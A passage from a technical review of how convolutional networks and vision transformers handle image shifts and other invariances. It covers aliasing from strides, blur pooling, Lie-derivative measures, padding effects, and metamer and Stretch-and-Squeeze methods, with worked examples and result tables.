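| ResNet-50 | Keras | 14% | 29% |
| DenseNet-121 | PyTorch | 6.8% | 19% |

Every image got the same kind of small change, whereas adversarial examples come from searching for the change that does the most damage. The crop results are the better guide to ordinary photographs, because the networks had not trained on small pictures surrounded by black.

A label can also flip because two categories were almost tied. Azulay and Weiss therefore measured how much the probability of the original top category changed. For the PyTorch ResNet-50, the average change was 4 percentage points with crops and 8.6 with a black background, so near-ties do not explain all of the flips.

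### What a stride does to a shift

The main cause is the stride. A layer with a stride of 2 keeps only every second position. If a feature map is 1, 0, 1, 0, the layer keeps 1, 1. If the image moves by one position, the map becomes 0, 1, 0, 1, and the layer keeps 0, 0. This effect, called aliasing, changes the average of the kept values from 1 to 0, although the full map contains the same numbers as before.

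Moving the image one more position restores the original values. In general, a layer with an effective stride of 32 is exactly equivariant only to shifts by multiples of 32 pixels both horizontally and vertically, or 1 in 1,024 of all whole-pixel shifts.

Aliasing disappears if the map varies slowly enough. The sampling theorem requires the sampling frequency to be at least twice the highest frequency in the map. For a stride of 2, the finest pattern allowed repeats every four positions, while 1, 0, 1, 0 repeats every two. If the condition holds, the kept positions xᵢ determine the response r at every position x:

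r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ)

where B is a fixed interpolation function. Azulay and Weiss proved that global average pooling then gives features that are invariant to shifts. Adding up both sides over all positions gives

Σₓ r(x) = K Σᵢ r(xᵢ)

where K is a constant. Away from the borders, shifting the image moves the full map without changing its total. The total of the kept values therefore can't change either.

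Suppose a channel detects dogs' ears and responds only when an ear is exactly in the centre of a unit's field. Its map might be 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0. With a stride of 2, the kept values add up to 4, but after a one-position shift they add up to 0. A less precise detector might give 0, 2, 4, 2, 0, 0. The kept values are then 0, 4, 0 before the shift and 0, 2, 2 after it, and both add up to 4. (This map doesn't strictly meet the sampling condition, which is sufficient but not necessary. With a stride of 2, the total is safe whenever the even and odd positions have equal sums.)

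Azulay and Weiss trained separate classifiers on the features of intermediate layers to see where the sensitivity to shifts develops. A one-pixel shift changed the answer less than 5% of the time for classifiers trained on early layers, and the rate rose with depth. This fits the layer scores that show equivariance falling with depth.

### Why random crops were not enough

A network could in principle learn smooth filters that avoid aliasing. Training on random crops seems to encourage this, since an image and a copy shifted by one pixel are equally likely to appear. But the training loss measures errors only on training images and their crops, so a network can reach a low loss without becoming invariant to shifts of every possible image.

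ImageNet makes this more likely because its photographs are so alike. Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes in pictures of Tibetan terriers and found that nearly all were centred close-ups of the face. They also varied the size of the embedded photographs. A one-pixel change altered the answer about 10% of the time at sizes near 220 pixels and, for the more modern networks, about 30% of the time at 100 pixels.

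Azulay and Weiss also scored how typical each test photograph was by comparing its ResNet-50 features with those of its ten nearest training images. The answer almost never changed for the most typical photographs, but it changed nearly 30% of the time for the least typical, even though this test used ordinary crops.

Networks also tend to give less confident answers for unusual photographs, and a small change to the image can alter those answers more easily. Azulay and Weiss found that one network's confidence predicted how stable the other networks were, but apparently less well than typicality did, so confidence is probably not the whole explanation.

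Augmenting the training data with a wider range of images helped within that range. Azulay and Weiss trained one ResNet-50 on shrunken CIFAR-10 images with black backgrounds and another on enlarged crops. Each network became more stable mainly for the kind of image it had trained on.

### Blurring before sampling

In signal processing, the standard way to prevent aliasing is to blur a signal before sampling it. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, showed how to combine this with max pooling. Max pooling with a stride of 2 is equivalent to taking the maximum at every position and then discarding every second result. Only the second step causes aliasing, so Zhang put a blur between the two.

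Zhang's example is the repeating row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Taking the maximum of each value and its right-hand neighbour gives 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. Ordinary pooling then keeps every second value, giving 0, 1, 0, 1, which totals 2. If the row moves by one position, pooling keeps 1, 1, 1, 1, which totals 4. Blurring the maxima with weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 before discarding any values changes the results to 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the original row and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 for the shifted one. The individual values still differ, but both totals are 3.

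The same method works for convolutions with a stride. The network computes the convolution at every position, rectifies it, blurs the result, and only then discards positions.

Zhang measured equivariance layer by layer in a VGG-13 trained on CIFAR-10. For every possible shift, he compared the shifted features of the original image with the features of the shifted image. Pixels that left on one side re-entered on the other, so borders did not affect the results. Every layer before the first subsampling step was perfectly equivariant. After that step, equivariance was exact only for shifts by an even number of pixels, and each further subsampling step doubled the required multiple. With blurring, the features stayed much closer to equivariance throughout the network.

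On ImageNet, Zhang also measured *consistency*, which is how often two randomly shifted versions of an image get the same label. These results are for the widest blur, which spans five positions.

| Network | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, blurred | Consistency, original | Consistency, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.6% | 56.6% | 78.2% | 82.5% |
| VGG-16 | 71.6% | 72.3% | 88.5% | 90.2% |
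| ResNet-18 | 69.7% | 71.4% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 77.0% | 89.2% | 91.3% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4% | 77.9% | 89.8% | 91.7% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 71.9% | 72.5% | 86.5% | 87.8% |

Accuracy rose slightly in nearly every network, which is surprising because blurring removes information. Adding blur to ResNet-50 made it more consistent than doubling its number of layers did. Blurring slows the network only slightly. A seven-position blur, the widest that Zhang tried on CIFAR-10, added 12.3% to the running time of the VGG-13.

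The network doesn't learn a good blur by itself. When Zhang let training adjust the five-position filter, consistency on CIFAR-10 fell from 98.4% to 97.3%. More blurring would have made the answers more consistent, but the training loss does not directly reward consistency.

The improvement is also partial. In a later version of their paper, Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks and found that a one-pixel shift still changed the answer about 15% of the time for small pictures on a black background, and up to 20% of the time for the least typical crops.

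Azulay and Weiss blame the nonlinearities for the shift sensitivity that remains after blurring. Suppose a layer blurs a single 1 with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and keeps every second value. Depending on the position of the 1, the result is 0, 4, 4, 0 or 1, 6, 1, 0. The blur makes both add up to 8. But if the next layer subtracts 5 from each value and rectifies, the first becomes all zeros and the second becomes 0, 1, 0, 0, so the totals differ again.

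Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks*, argue that Zhang blurred in some of the wrong places. A filter several positions wide can learn to blur, but a 1 × 1 filter can't, even with data augmentation, because it covers only one position. ResNets use 1 × 1 filters with a stride of 2 in some of their shortcuts. Vasconcelos and colleagues added blurs mainly where the network could not learn them, and report that their design is more accurate than Zhang's and uses fewer and smaller blurs.

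### The Lie derivative

Tests with whole-pixel shifts miss part of the problem because real objects also move by fractions of a pixel, and even rectification is not equivariant to such shifts. Suppose two neighbouring responses are −2 and 4. A half-pixel shift by linear interpolation gives their average, 1, which rectification leaves unchanged. Rectifying before the shift gives 0 and 4, whose average is 2, so the result depends on the order of the two operations.

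Rectification puts sharp corners into a smooth wave, and the corners contain frequencies too high for the grid to represent. On the grid, they show up as lower frequencies. With 8 samples, for example, a wave with 6 cycles looks exactly like one with 2. If the 6-cycle wave moves to the right, the 2-cycle wave appears to move to the left, much as wheels in films can seem to spin backwards.

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measure the effect of extremely small shifts. Let Tₜ stand for a shift by t pixels. They shift the image by t, compute the network's response, shift the response back by t, and take the derivative at t = 0:

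Lf(x) = d/dt [T₋ₜ f(Tₜx)] at t = 0

If f is equivariant, shifting back exactly cancels the first shift, so the result doesn't depend on t and the derivative is zero. Class scores have no positions, so the shift back is left out for them, and the derivative measures invariance. The error score is the squared length of Lf(x), divided by the number of outputs and averaged over images. Replacing the shift with a rotation or a change of scale gives the score for that transformation.

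The Lie derivative also obeys a chain rule, which makes it possible to divide a network's error among its layers. If layer h feeds layer f, then

L(f∘h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + J × (Lh)(x)

where J describes how strongly f responds to small changes in its input. Suppose each layer has a single output, h has an error of 0.2, and f has an error of 0.1 and triples small changes. The total is 0.1 + 3 × 0.2 = 0.7, of which h contributes 0.6. A layer with a small error can therefore matter a lot if later layers amplify it. Contributions can also cancel. If f's own error were −0.1, the total would be 0.5, although the sizes of the two contributions would still add up to 0.7.

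In convolutional networks, much of the error came from downsampling and nonlinearities. In vision transformers, the largest share came from the initial division into patches, which is a convolution with a stride as wide as the patch. Most of the rest was spread across the other nonlinear operations, including attention. In ResNet-50, each layer contributed almost the same share of the error for rotation and rescaling as it did for shifts, which suggests that aliasing is the main cause of all three.

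Gruver and colleagues then compared 410 pretrained classifiers. More accurate models had lower equivariance errors, and convolutional networks and transformers with the same accuracy did not differ significantly. Some transformers were more equivariant than convolutional networks. This comparison concerns the final output, so it doesn't contradict the transformers' lower scores in intermediate layers.

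Larger models, more training data and better training methods often reduced the error more than Zhang's blur did. One of the better methods used CutMix and Mixup (which blends whole images), although neither has an obvious connection to shifts. A better training method could improve both equivariance and accuracy, so these comparisons do not show that equivariance causes accuracy.

A low error can also mean that a network hardly responds to its input, as with Schlesinger and colleagues' untrained network. But the trend here is probably real, because it also appeared when Gruver and colleagues counted label changes under shifts of up to 10 pixels.

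All kinds of models had higher errors on test images than on training images, and even higher errors on medical images unlike any in their training data. Convolutional networks had no clear advantage here. These increases in error support Azulay and Weiss's conclusion that learned invariance is weaker on unfamiliar images.

### How borders reveal position

Even a network without strides can treat two positions differently, because images have edges. Suppose a filter three positions wide copies the value to the right of its center and ignores the other two. With zero padding, it turns the row 0, 0, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1, 0, but it turns 1, 0, 0, 0 into all zeros, because the unit that would copy the first value lies outside the image. The maximum over the map is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, so it depends on which end the bright pixel is on.

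Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, tested whether networks use position cues when they don't need to. The task was to decide whether a red square was to the left or right of a green one. In the training images, pairs with red on the left were always near the top and pairs with green on the left were always near the bottom, so the network could also get the answer from the pair's height in the image. They then tested the network on pairs placed as in training and on pairs with top and bottom swapped.

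| Border treatment | Usual places | Swapped places |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Wrap-around padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full convolution | 89.7% | 89.7% |

With the two common border treatments, the network relied almost entirely on position and got nearly every swapped pair wrong. Wrap-around padding, which fills each border with pixels from the opposite side, and full convolution, which adds enough zeros for every filter weight to reach every pixel, both removed the position cue. Wrap-around padding also puts unrelated parts of the image next to each other, which may explain its lower accuracy.

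Image borders affect how a network processes regions far from them. A ResNet-18 could learn to tell a location in the top left from one in the bottom right even when both were at least 128 pixels from any edge, which is farther than any pixel in a standard 224-pixel image can be.

Ordinary classifiers also contain information about position. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, froze networks trained on ImageNet and trained one small convolutional layer to predict each position's horizontal coordinate from the networks' features. The predictions' correlation with the true coordinate was 0.74 for VGG-16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152, compared with 0.01 when the layer was given only the image. Removing the padding from VGG-16 lowered the correlation to 0.38.

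This is compatible with Kayhan and van Gemert's result for networks without padding, because the tests measure different things. Without padding, every unit applies the same calculation to a patch of real image, so nothing indicates where the unit is. But fewer units cover a pixel near the edge than one in the middle, so the maximum over all units can still depend on where an object is.

On a 200-class part of ImageNet, full convolution raised ResNet-50's consistency from 90.2% to 91.4%, and adding Zhang's blur raised it to 92.8%. Training took only 15% longer. Full convolution also helped when data was scarce, raising accuracy from 26.4% to 31.1% with 50 training images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Removing position information isn't always desirable, though. Sofas do tend to be near the bottom of photographs, and Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*,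 found that position information helps on some tasks and hurts on others.

### Newer models

In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) repeated the one-pixel test on larger, more recent models. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the object stays fully visible in every crop, and moved the crop by one pixel. This removes one row or column of pixels from the image and adds a new one, as when a camera turns slightly.

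Azulay and Weiss measured how often a random shift changed the label, and how often at least one shift of up to one pixel did. They also used each model's features to find the most similar of about 1,300 images in the same category, and checked whether a shift changed the result.

| Model | Accuracy | Label changes, random shift | Label changes, worst shift | Nearest image changes, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
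| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 5.5% | 13.6% | 53.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 2.1% | 5.7% | 34.4% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3% | 5.6% | 14.6% | 43.0% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 2.4% | 6.6% | 37.6% |
| AFC | 74.9% | 1.0% | 2.7% | 10.2% |

ConvNeXt-L is a modern convolutional network. OpenCLIP learned from two billion images with captions, and DINOv2 learned from images without labels. AFC is a convolutional network designed to avoid aliasing. (OpenCLIP's accuracy comes from a simpler classification method than the others', so its label results are not directly comparable.)

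Shifman and Weiss emphasise that one-pixel shifts substantially change the features for about 40% of images. That figure comes from the very strict test in the last column. Among 1,300 pictures of golf balls, several may be almost equally similar to the original, so a tiny change in the features can change which one ranks first. The best models' labels were clearly more stable than ResNet-50's, but some one-pixel shift still changed DINOv2's label for about 1 image in 15.

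### Fixes that guarantee invariance

The simplest fix is to remove the strides. Azulay and Weiss trained a network without strides on CIFAR-10, and it was perfectly invariant to shifts with about the same accuracy as a network with strides, roughly 80%. For large images, this requires too much computation to be practical. Zhang estimated that avoiding subsampling in a VGG network multiplies the computation by 4 in the second block of layers and by 256 in the fifth.

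*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) keeps the strides but changes how positions are selected. A stride of 2 can keep either the even or the odd positions, and the method picks the set with the stronger responses. For the responses 1, 0, 1, 0, it keeps 1, 1 both before and after a shift. The method doesn't need blur, although adding it can improve accuracy.

This guarantee holds for wrap-around shifts, where pixels that leave on one side return on the other. When a camera moves, new pixels enter the image instead. AFC has a similar guarantee, but the table shows that its labels still changed when new pixels entered.

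Shifman and Weiss's method works on ordinary shifts and needs no retraining. It scores every 140 × 140 crop of the image with a fixed formula and passes only the highest-scoring crop to the classifier. If the image moves by a pixel, the same crop is usually still there and still scores highest, so the classifier gives exactly the same answer. The formula doesn't have to find the object, and even a random filter works as long as it always gives the same crop the same score.

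The method fails if the winning crop is at the edge and moves out of the image, or if a better one moves in. For an image n pixels wide, a crop k wide and shifts of up to Δ pixels, the chance that some shift changes the answer is at most

1 − ((n − k + 1 − 2Δ)/(n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²

provided that the winning crop is equally likely to be anywhere. With n = 224, k = 140 and Δ = 1, this is 9%. The measured rate for DINOv2 was much lower, at 1.2% compared with 6.6% without the method, because different crops often get the same label. Accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%, since the classifier sees less of each image. Smaller crops would make the answers more stable but less accurate. The protection also weakens for larger shifts: with shifts of up to 9 pixels, the label could still change for 10.6% of images. The classifier itself is no more invariant than before, because the method works by giving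 it the same input.

Larger shifts cause a separate problem in networks such as VGG-16, whose fully connected layers have different weights for each position. Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, replaced these layers with global average pooling. They tested the modified networks on 160 ImageNet categories with shifts of up to 50 pixels. "Loss" is the average drop in accuracy compared with unshifted images.

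| Version | Average accuracy | Loss | Trainable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 baseline | 0.64 | 0.09 | 5,243,040 |
| Pooling after every block | 0.636 | 0.05 | 235,680 |
| Pooling at the end only | 0.664 | 0.06 | 82,080 |

Pooling after every block nearly halved the loss in accuracy. But adding that loss back to the average accuracy suggests that this version gets only about 0.69 on unshifted images, compared with 0.73 for the baseline. Pooling only at the end seems the better compromise, because it gets about 0.72 on unshifted images and has by far the fewest weights to train.

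Global average pooling does not solve the one-pixel problem. In tests on handwritten digits, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues found that accuracy dropped and recovered periodically as the image moved, peaking whenever the shift was a multiple of the pooling window size. ResNet-50 has global average pooling, and in Azulay and Weiss's tests it was no more stable than VGG-16.

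## Finding images that a network treats as the same: Cadena and colleagues, 2018

Most of the measures so far test a transformation that the researcher chooses, such as a shift or a rotation, so they can miss other changes that a unit is invariant to. For example, a unit that detects a dark grid might respond equally to the grid on a yellow or a blue background, and rotating the images would not reveal this.

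In *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) searched for such changes automatically. Their method generates a set of images that all excite one unit strongly but differ from each other as much as possible. The unit tolerates whatever varies across the set.

### Several images instead of one

Feature visualisation often involves searching for the single image that excites a unit most. Cadena and colleagues used a model of a complex cell to show a limitation of this method. The model follows Hubel and Wiesel's proposal, so it responds to stripes at one angle, nearly regardless of their phase. Because the simple cells that feed it are slightly uneven, one phase produces a stronger response than the others, and four of six searches for the best image ended at that phase. A search on a simple cell would also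 produce a single striped patch, so the image isn't enough to tell the two types of cell apart.

Their own method starts with a batch of noise images, each the size of the unit's receptive field, and adjusts the pixels to maximise

L = Σᵢ yᵢ + α Σᵢ log P(xᵢ) + λ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here yᵢ is the unit's response to image xᵢ. P(xᵢ) is the probability of xᵢ under a separate model of natural images, so this term discourages noise. The distance d is measured between two images' features in the preceding convolutional layer, and the last term pushes the two most similar images apart.

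Using the smallest distance instead of the average prevents the images from forming clusters. Suppose three striped patches share one phase and three others are half a cycle away. The average pairwise phase difference is 108°, the same as for six evenly spaced phases. But the smallest difference is 0° for the clustered patches and 60° for the evenly spaced ones.

A larger λ makes the images more varied but eventually weakens the unit's response. For each unit, Cadena and colleagues chose the largest λ that kept the average response above 90% of the maximum. For the model complex cell, they set the limit at 80%, and the patches spread evenly over all phases.

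### Textures and shapes in early layers

Cadena and colleagues then applied the method to VGG-19. In conv3_1, the first convolution of the third block, the smallest distance between images at least doubled for every unit and grew up to 100-fold for some, while the response fell by no more than 10%. Units in a network with random weights were much less tolerant, so the invariance is largely learned. The 100-fold increase is less impressive than it sounds because the baseline images, generated without the distance term, can be nearly identical.

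One conv3_1 unit responded to a dark grid on a brighter background of any colour. Its response depended on the spacing of the grid lines but not on their position or angle. Another unit responded to a circular pattern in the lower half of its receptive field. It was sensitive to the position of the pattern but tolerated changes in the pattern's size and colour.

To measure phase invariance, Cadena and colleagues generated a picture twice as large as the unit's receptive field and adjusted it to maximize the unit's average response to crops from everywhere in it. They divided this average by the average response to the varied images. For some units the two averages were similar, which means near-perfect phase invariance. Some of these units respond to a whole texture regardless of how it is shifted, as complex cells do with stripes.

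To measure tolerance of local deformation, Cadena and colleagues averaged the pixels of each pair of varied images and tested the unit on the averaged images. Averaging two sets of stripes that differ only in phase gives stripes at an intermediate phase, so a unit that tolerates small shifts in each edge of a shape should still respond to the average. Averaging two grids at different angles produces a jumble, and texture units responded much less to it.

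A complex cell would score high on both tests, but VGG-19 units that scored high on one tended to score low on the other. Within the third block, later layers were less phase-invariant than earlier ones, so phase invariance does not always increase with depth.

ResNet-50's early layers had almost no phase-invariant units, although many of their units tolerated local deformation. Because both networks were trained on the same photographs, the difference between them suggests that architecture affects which invariances a network learns. The experiment included only one network of each type, so it can't show which part of the architecture is responsible.

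Cadena and colleagues also examined a small network trained to predict the responses of cells in the primary visual cortex of monkeys. They found simple and complex cells but no other major invariances. They concluded that the real cells probably have no other major invariances, but this conclusion depends on how well the network models them.

### Stretch-and-Squeeze

This search follows gradients, which researchers can't compute for a cell in an animal. Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, introduced a method called Stretch-and-Squeeze that needs only the responses. It works as follows:

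1. Choose a target unit, a reference image that excites it, and an earlier stage of the network. The pixels count as a stage.
2. Produce 50 images with an image generator, a pretrained network that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture.
3. Measure how far each image is from the reference at the chosen stage, and how much the target unit's response differs from its response to the reference. The search tries to "stretch" the distance and "squeeze" the difference in response.
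4. Rank the images, use the best 30% to choose new lists of numbers, and repeat up to 500 times.

An image ranks above another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. Suppose image A is 200 units from the reference and changes the response by 10, B is 250 away and changes it by 30, and C is 180 away and changes it by 20. A ranks above C because it is farther from the reference and changes the response less. B is farther away than A but changes the response more, so the two tie. The method breaks such ties in favour of the image that changes the response less, in this case A.

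Tausani and colleagues mostly targeted ResNet-50's output units, such as the one for "cup". They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a "robust" one trained by *adversarial training*, in which a network learns to classify images correctly despite small changes chosen to fool it.

For 77 output units of the robust network, stretching in pixel space moved the images further from the reference than typical ImageNet photographs are from each other. Responses fell by 34% on average, which is a much looser standard than Cadena and colleagues' 90% threshold. But the references were optimised images that excite the units unusually strongly, and most of the stretched images still produced responses in the top 0.1% of those to natural images.

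The images were also further from the reference in pixel distance than rotated, shifted or rescaled copies, and they preserved the response better than the strongest of these transformations did. Pixel distance is a crude measure, though, because changing an image's brightness can make the distance large without making the object look very different.

The kind of change depended on where they stretched:

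- *Pixels:* mainly brightness and contrast.
- *A middle layer:* mainly texture and colour.
- *A deep layer:* more abstract changes, such as a new viewpoint or several objects instead of one.

These descriptions come from looking at examples, but the three groups of images do differ. Guessing an image's group would be right 33% of the time, while a simple classifier could identify the group from the image's pixels almost perfectly for the ordinary network and more than 80% of the time for the robust one.

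### Whether people recognise the stretched images

Tausani and colleagues showed such images to 25 people for 50 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among 12 categories. They recognised images from the robust network better than those from the ordinary one. Recognition got worse as the stretching moved to deeper layers of the robust network, but for the ordinary network, the images from the deep layer were the easiest to recognise.

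People also recognised the image that most excited each of the robust network's output units about as well as they recognised photographs. Those images alone would have suggested that adversarial training had brought the network very close to human vision.

The table shows how often six other architectures, each in an ordinary and a robust version, gave the right category in the same test.

| Network that supplied the images | Stretched stage | Ordinary observers | Robust observers |
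|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Pixels | 40% | 22% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Middle layer | 48% | 26% |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | Deep layer | 78% | 64% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | Pixels | 84% | 94% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | Middle layer | 72% | 86% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | Deep layer | 72% | 89% |

The gap between the two ResNets narrows with depth for the observer networks, as it does for people. For the robust ResNet, the observer networks also show a drop from pixels to the middle layer, but no clear drop after that.

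The decline also depends on the kind of adversarial training. The robust ResNet-50 was trained on image changes with a limited total size. For another version, trained with a limit on the change to each pixel, similarly trained networks' recognition of the invariances stayed high or improved with depth.

The method works with incomplete recordings, which matters for experiments on animals. When Tausani and colleagues measured the distance using only 100 of the middle layer's 200,704 units, the search found similar changes.

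### Metamers

Stretch-and-Squeeze preserves the response of one unit, while a *metamer* preserves the responses of a whole layer. The term comes from colour vision, where two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) generated metamers for a range of networks and tested whether people could recognise them.

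To make a metamer, they ran a photograph through the network and recorded the activations A at one layer. They then started from noise and changed its pixels over 24,000 steps to minimise

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where A′ is the layer's response to the new image. If the match is close, every later layer also responds almost identically, so the network gives the metamer the same label as the photograph. Feather and colleagues kept only metamers that matched far better than random pairs of images did and that received the right label.

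If no shortcuts bypass a layer, two images that produce exactly the same activations there also produce the same activations in every later layer. Invariance in this strict sense therefore can't decrease with depth. The scores that fall with depth instead measure how much responses change relative to some baseline.

The human test used 400 photographs from 16 categories. People saw a photograph or a metamer for 300 milliseconds and chose a category. Feather and colleagues did not ask whether the metamer looked identical to the photograph, because people can notice differences that don't affect the category. A network with human-like invariances for this task should at least produce metamers that people put in the right category.

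Metamers from early layers closely resembled the original photographs, and people easily recognised them. Recognition fell from layer to layer and was near chance at the last stages in all ten networks of the main experiments. Many metamers from late layers looked like noise, although the network classified them as reliably as photographs.

Training without labels did not solve the problem, and neither did training on images with altered textures, which makes networks rely more on shape. Networks trained to recognise spoken words had the same problem with sounds.

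This is strong evidence that late layers discard differences that people need for recognition. Passing the test would prove much less, because a network that copied its input would also pass. Its only metamer for a photograph would be the photograph itself.

Feather and colleagues suggest that the brain may not discard differences the way these networks do. It could represent an object's identity and pose separately, and read out the identity without losing the pose. People could then give the same answer for many views of an object without having an invariant representation of it.

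### Invariances peculiar to one network

Other networks also generally failed to recognise metamers from late layers of an ordinary ResNet-50. Across 219 layers of various networks, the metamers people recognised were mostly the ones other networks recognised. Networks trained on the same task should share any invariances the task requires, so many of these invariances seem to be specific to the individual network.

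People might also have individual quirks of this kind, but nobody can currently generate metamers for a person's visual system to find out. Feather and colleagues argue that such quirks are not inevitable in recognition, because changes to training and architecture reduced them.

Adversarial training made metamers from late layers much more recognisable to people, but they were still harder to recognise than photographs. Training with random changes of the same size did not have this effect. The benefit doesn't seem to come from robustness itself, because among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation between robustness and human recognition was only 0.31 and not statistically significant.

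Reducing aliasing helped too. Feather and colleagues compared an AlexNet that blurred before sampling, much as Zhang had proposed, with one whose first stage imitated the primary visual cortex. The two were equally robust to adversarial changes, but people recognised the blurring network's metamers better, especially those from intermediate layers. Metamers from the last layers were only slightly easier to recognise. Aliasing is therefore probably one cause of the mismatch between networks and people, but not the main cause in the last layers.

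Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tried to remove the quirks by matching several networks at once. They adjusted the image for ten steps to suit one network, then ten steps for the next, and so on for 40,000 steps. With four convolutional networks, the late metamers looked recognisable, and other networks classified them well. Recognition of late metamers averaged about 42%, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments.

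Ordinary transformers did not produce recognisable late metamers even as a group. Adversarially trained transformers produced natural-looking images, but other networks often misclassified them. Lukas and colleagues judged the images with other networks and automatic image measures instead of a controlled test with people. Their result fits the idea that each network has its own quirks, since an image that works for four networks has to avoid the quirks of all four. It doesn't make any single network more human-like.

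The most recent test is *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (Ono, Yamashita and colleagues, 2026). They fitted 80 image classifiers from 15 families, such as VGG, ResNet and vision transformers, each to predict brain scans of eight people looking at photographs. They then generated 9,000 metamers, each preserving the predicted brain responses for all the classifiers in one family.

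For models in the same family, the average error was 0.087, where 0 means identical predictions and 1 is the typical difference between two unrelated images. For models in other families, it was 0.413. The pattern of errors between families was almost the same for different sets of images. Models can therefore be fitted to the same brain responses and still differ consistently in which image changes they ignore. The experiment doesn't show which family is right, because Ono and colleagues did not scan people looking at the metamers.

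Researchers have also extended the method beyond vision, for example in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025). *MAME* (2025) uses feedback from people to guide the search.

### Images unlike photographs

Late metamers look like noise, which a classifier never has to handle in normal use, so its behaviour on them may reveal little about how it treats photographs. Geirhos and colleagues' results on feature visualisation give some support to this concern.

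Feather and colleagues accept that networks with similar behaviour on photographs can easily differ on other images, but they argue that the mismatch is not inevitable because some networks do much better than others on the same test. They also added a smoothness penalty, taken from Mahendran and Vedaldi, to make the metamers of an ordinary AlexNet look more natural. People recognised these metamers better than those made without the penalty, but not as well as metamers from an adversarially trained network.

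The penalty also made it harder to match the activations. With the strongest penalty, only 2 of 400 metamers from AlexNet's first layer passed the matching criteria. A penalty can hide a mismatch, because some of what people recognise may come from the penalty rather than the network.

In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) showed how much the choice of penalty matters. They matched the second-to-last layer of each network in three ways: with no penalty, with penalties that favour natural-looking images, and with a penalty that pushes the image to look as different as possible from the original. The table shows how often the result was closer to the original than to the starting noise on an automatic measure of visual similarity.

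| Network | Training images | No penalty | Natural-looking | As different as possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 51% | 46% | 14% |
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 21% | 1% |
| Robust ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 63% | 79% | 0% |
| Robust VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 0% | 41% | 1% |

With no penalty, the robust ResNet-18 seems far more human-like than the robust VGG-16. The gap is much smaller with the penalties that favor natural-looking images, and it disappears with the last penalty. Nanda and colleagues recommend using no penalty when comparing networks, because the penalties make networks look better or worse than they are.

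The last column shows that even robust networks treat some very different-looking images as the same. A metamer generated without a penalty is therefore only a sample of the images a network treats as the same, and the search may find some kinds of metamer more easily than others. But the low scores are partly a product of the method, because the penalty and the scores use the same type of similarity measure. That measure also underestimates human recognition. Without the penalty, people matched 99.5% of the robust ResNet-50's images to the original, compared with 54% for the automatic measure.

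### The influence of the image generator

Stretch-and-Squeeze avoids noise by searching only among images that its generator can produce. This makes the results easier to interpret, but the search can't find changes outside the generator's range. Tausani and colleagues noticed that their images from the ordinary ResNet-50 lacked the fine, noisy patterns that usually appear when researchers optimise images for such networks, and they attributed this to the generator.

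They chose a fairly old generator because newer ones would add photorealistic detail that units in early and middle layers probably don't represent. The older one still biases the results towards natural images, as does the model of natural images in Cadena and colleagues' objective.

The generator may explain part of the disagreement between the two methods. For the deep layer of the ordinary ResNet-50, ordinary observer networks recognised 78% of the Stretch-and-Squeeze images but only 31% of the metamers. Tausani and colleagues attribute this difference to the methods' opposite aims, because a metamer stays as close as possible to the reference within a layer while their method moves as far from it as possible.

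Their own measurements also raise the possibility that the ordinary network's deep metamers in this comparison were poor matches, which would make the 31% hard to interpret. In that deep layer, the metamers were on average 357 units from the original photographs, while two photographs of the same category were 385 apart. A successful metamer should be much closer to its original, as in the robust network, where the distances were 8 and 239. Feather and colleagues excluded metamers that failed to match, so their own results don't have this problem.

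## Whether these measurements predict what a classifier does

Receptive fields and invariance scores describe what happens inside a network, but they don't always show what its answers depend on. In Zeiler and Fergus's car example, the strongest layer-5 feature map responded to text, while the label depended on the wheel. Researchers have tested how well these measurements predict behaviour by comparing them with accuracy across many networks, and by deliberately altering networks and recording how their answers changed.

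### Field width and accuracy

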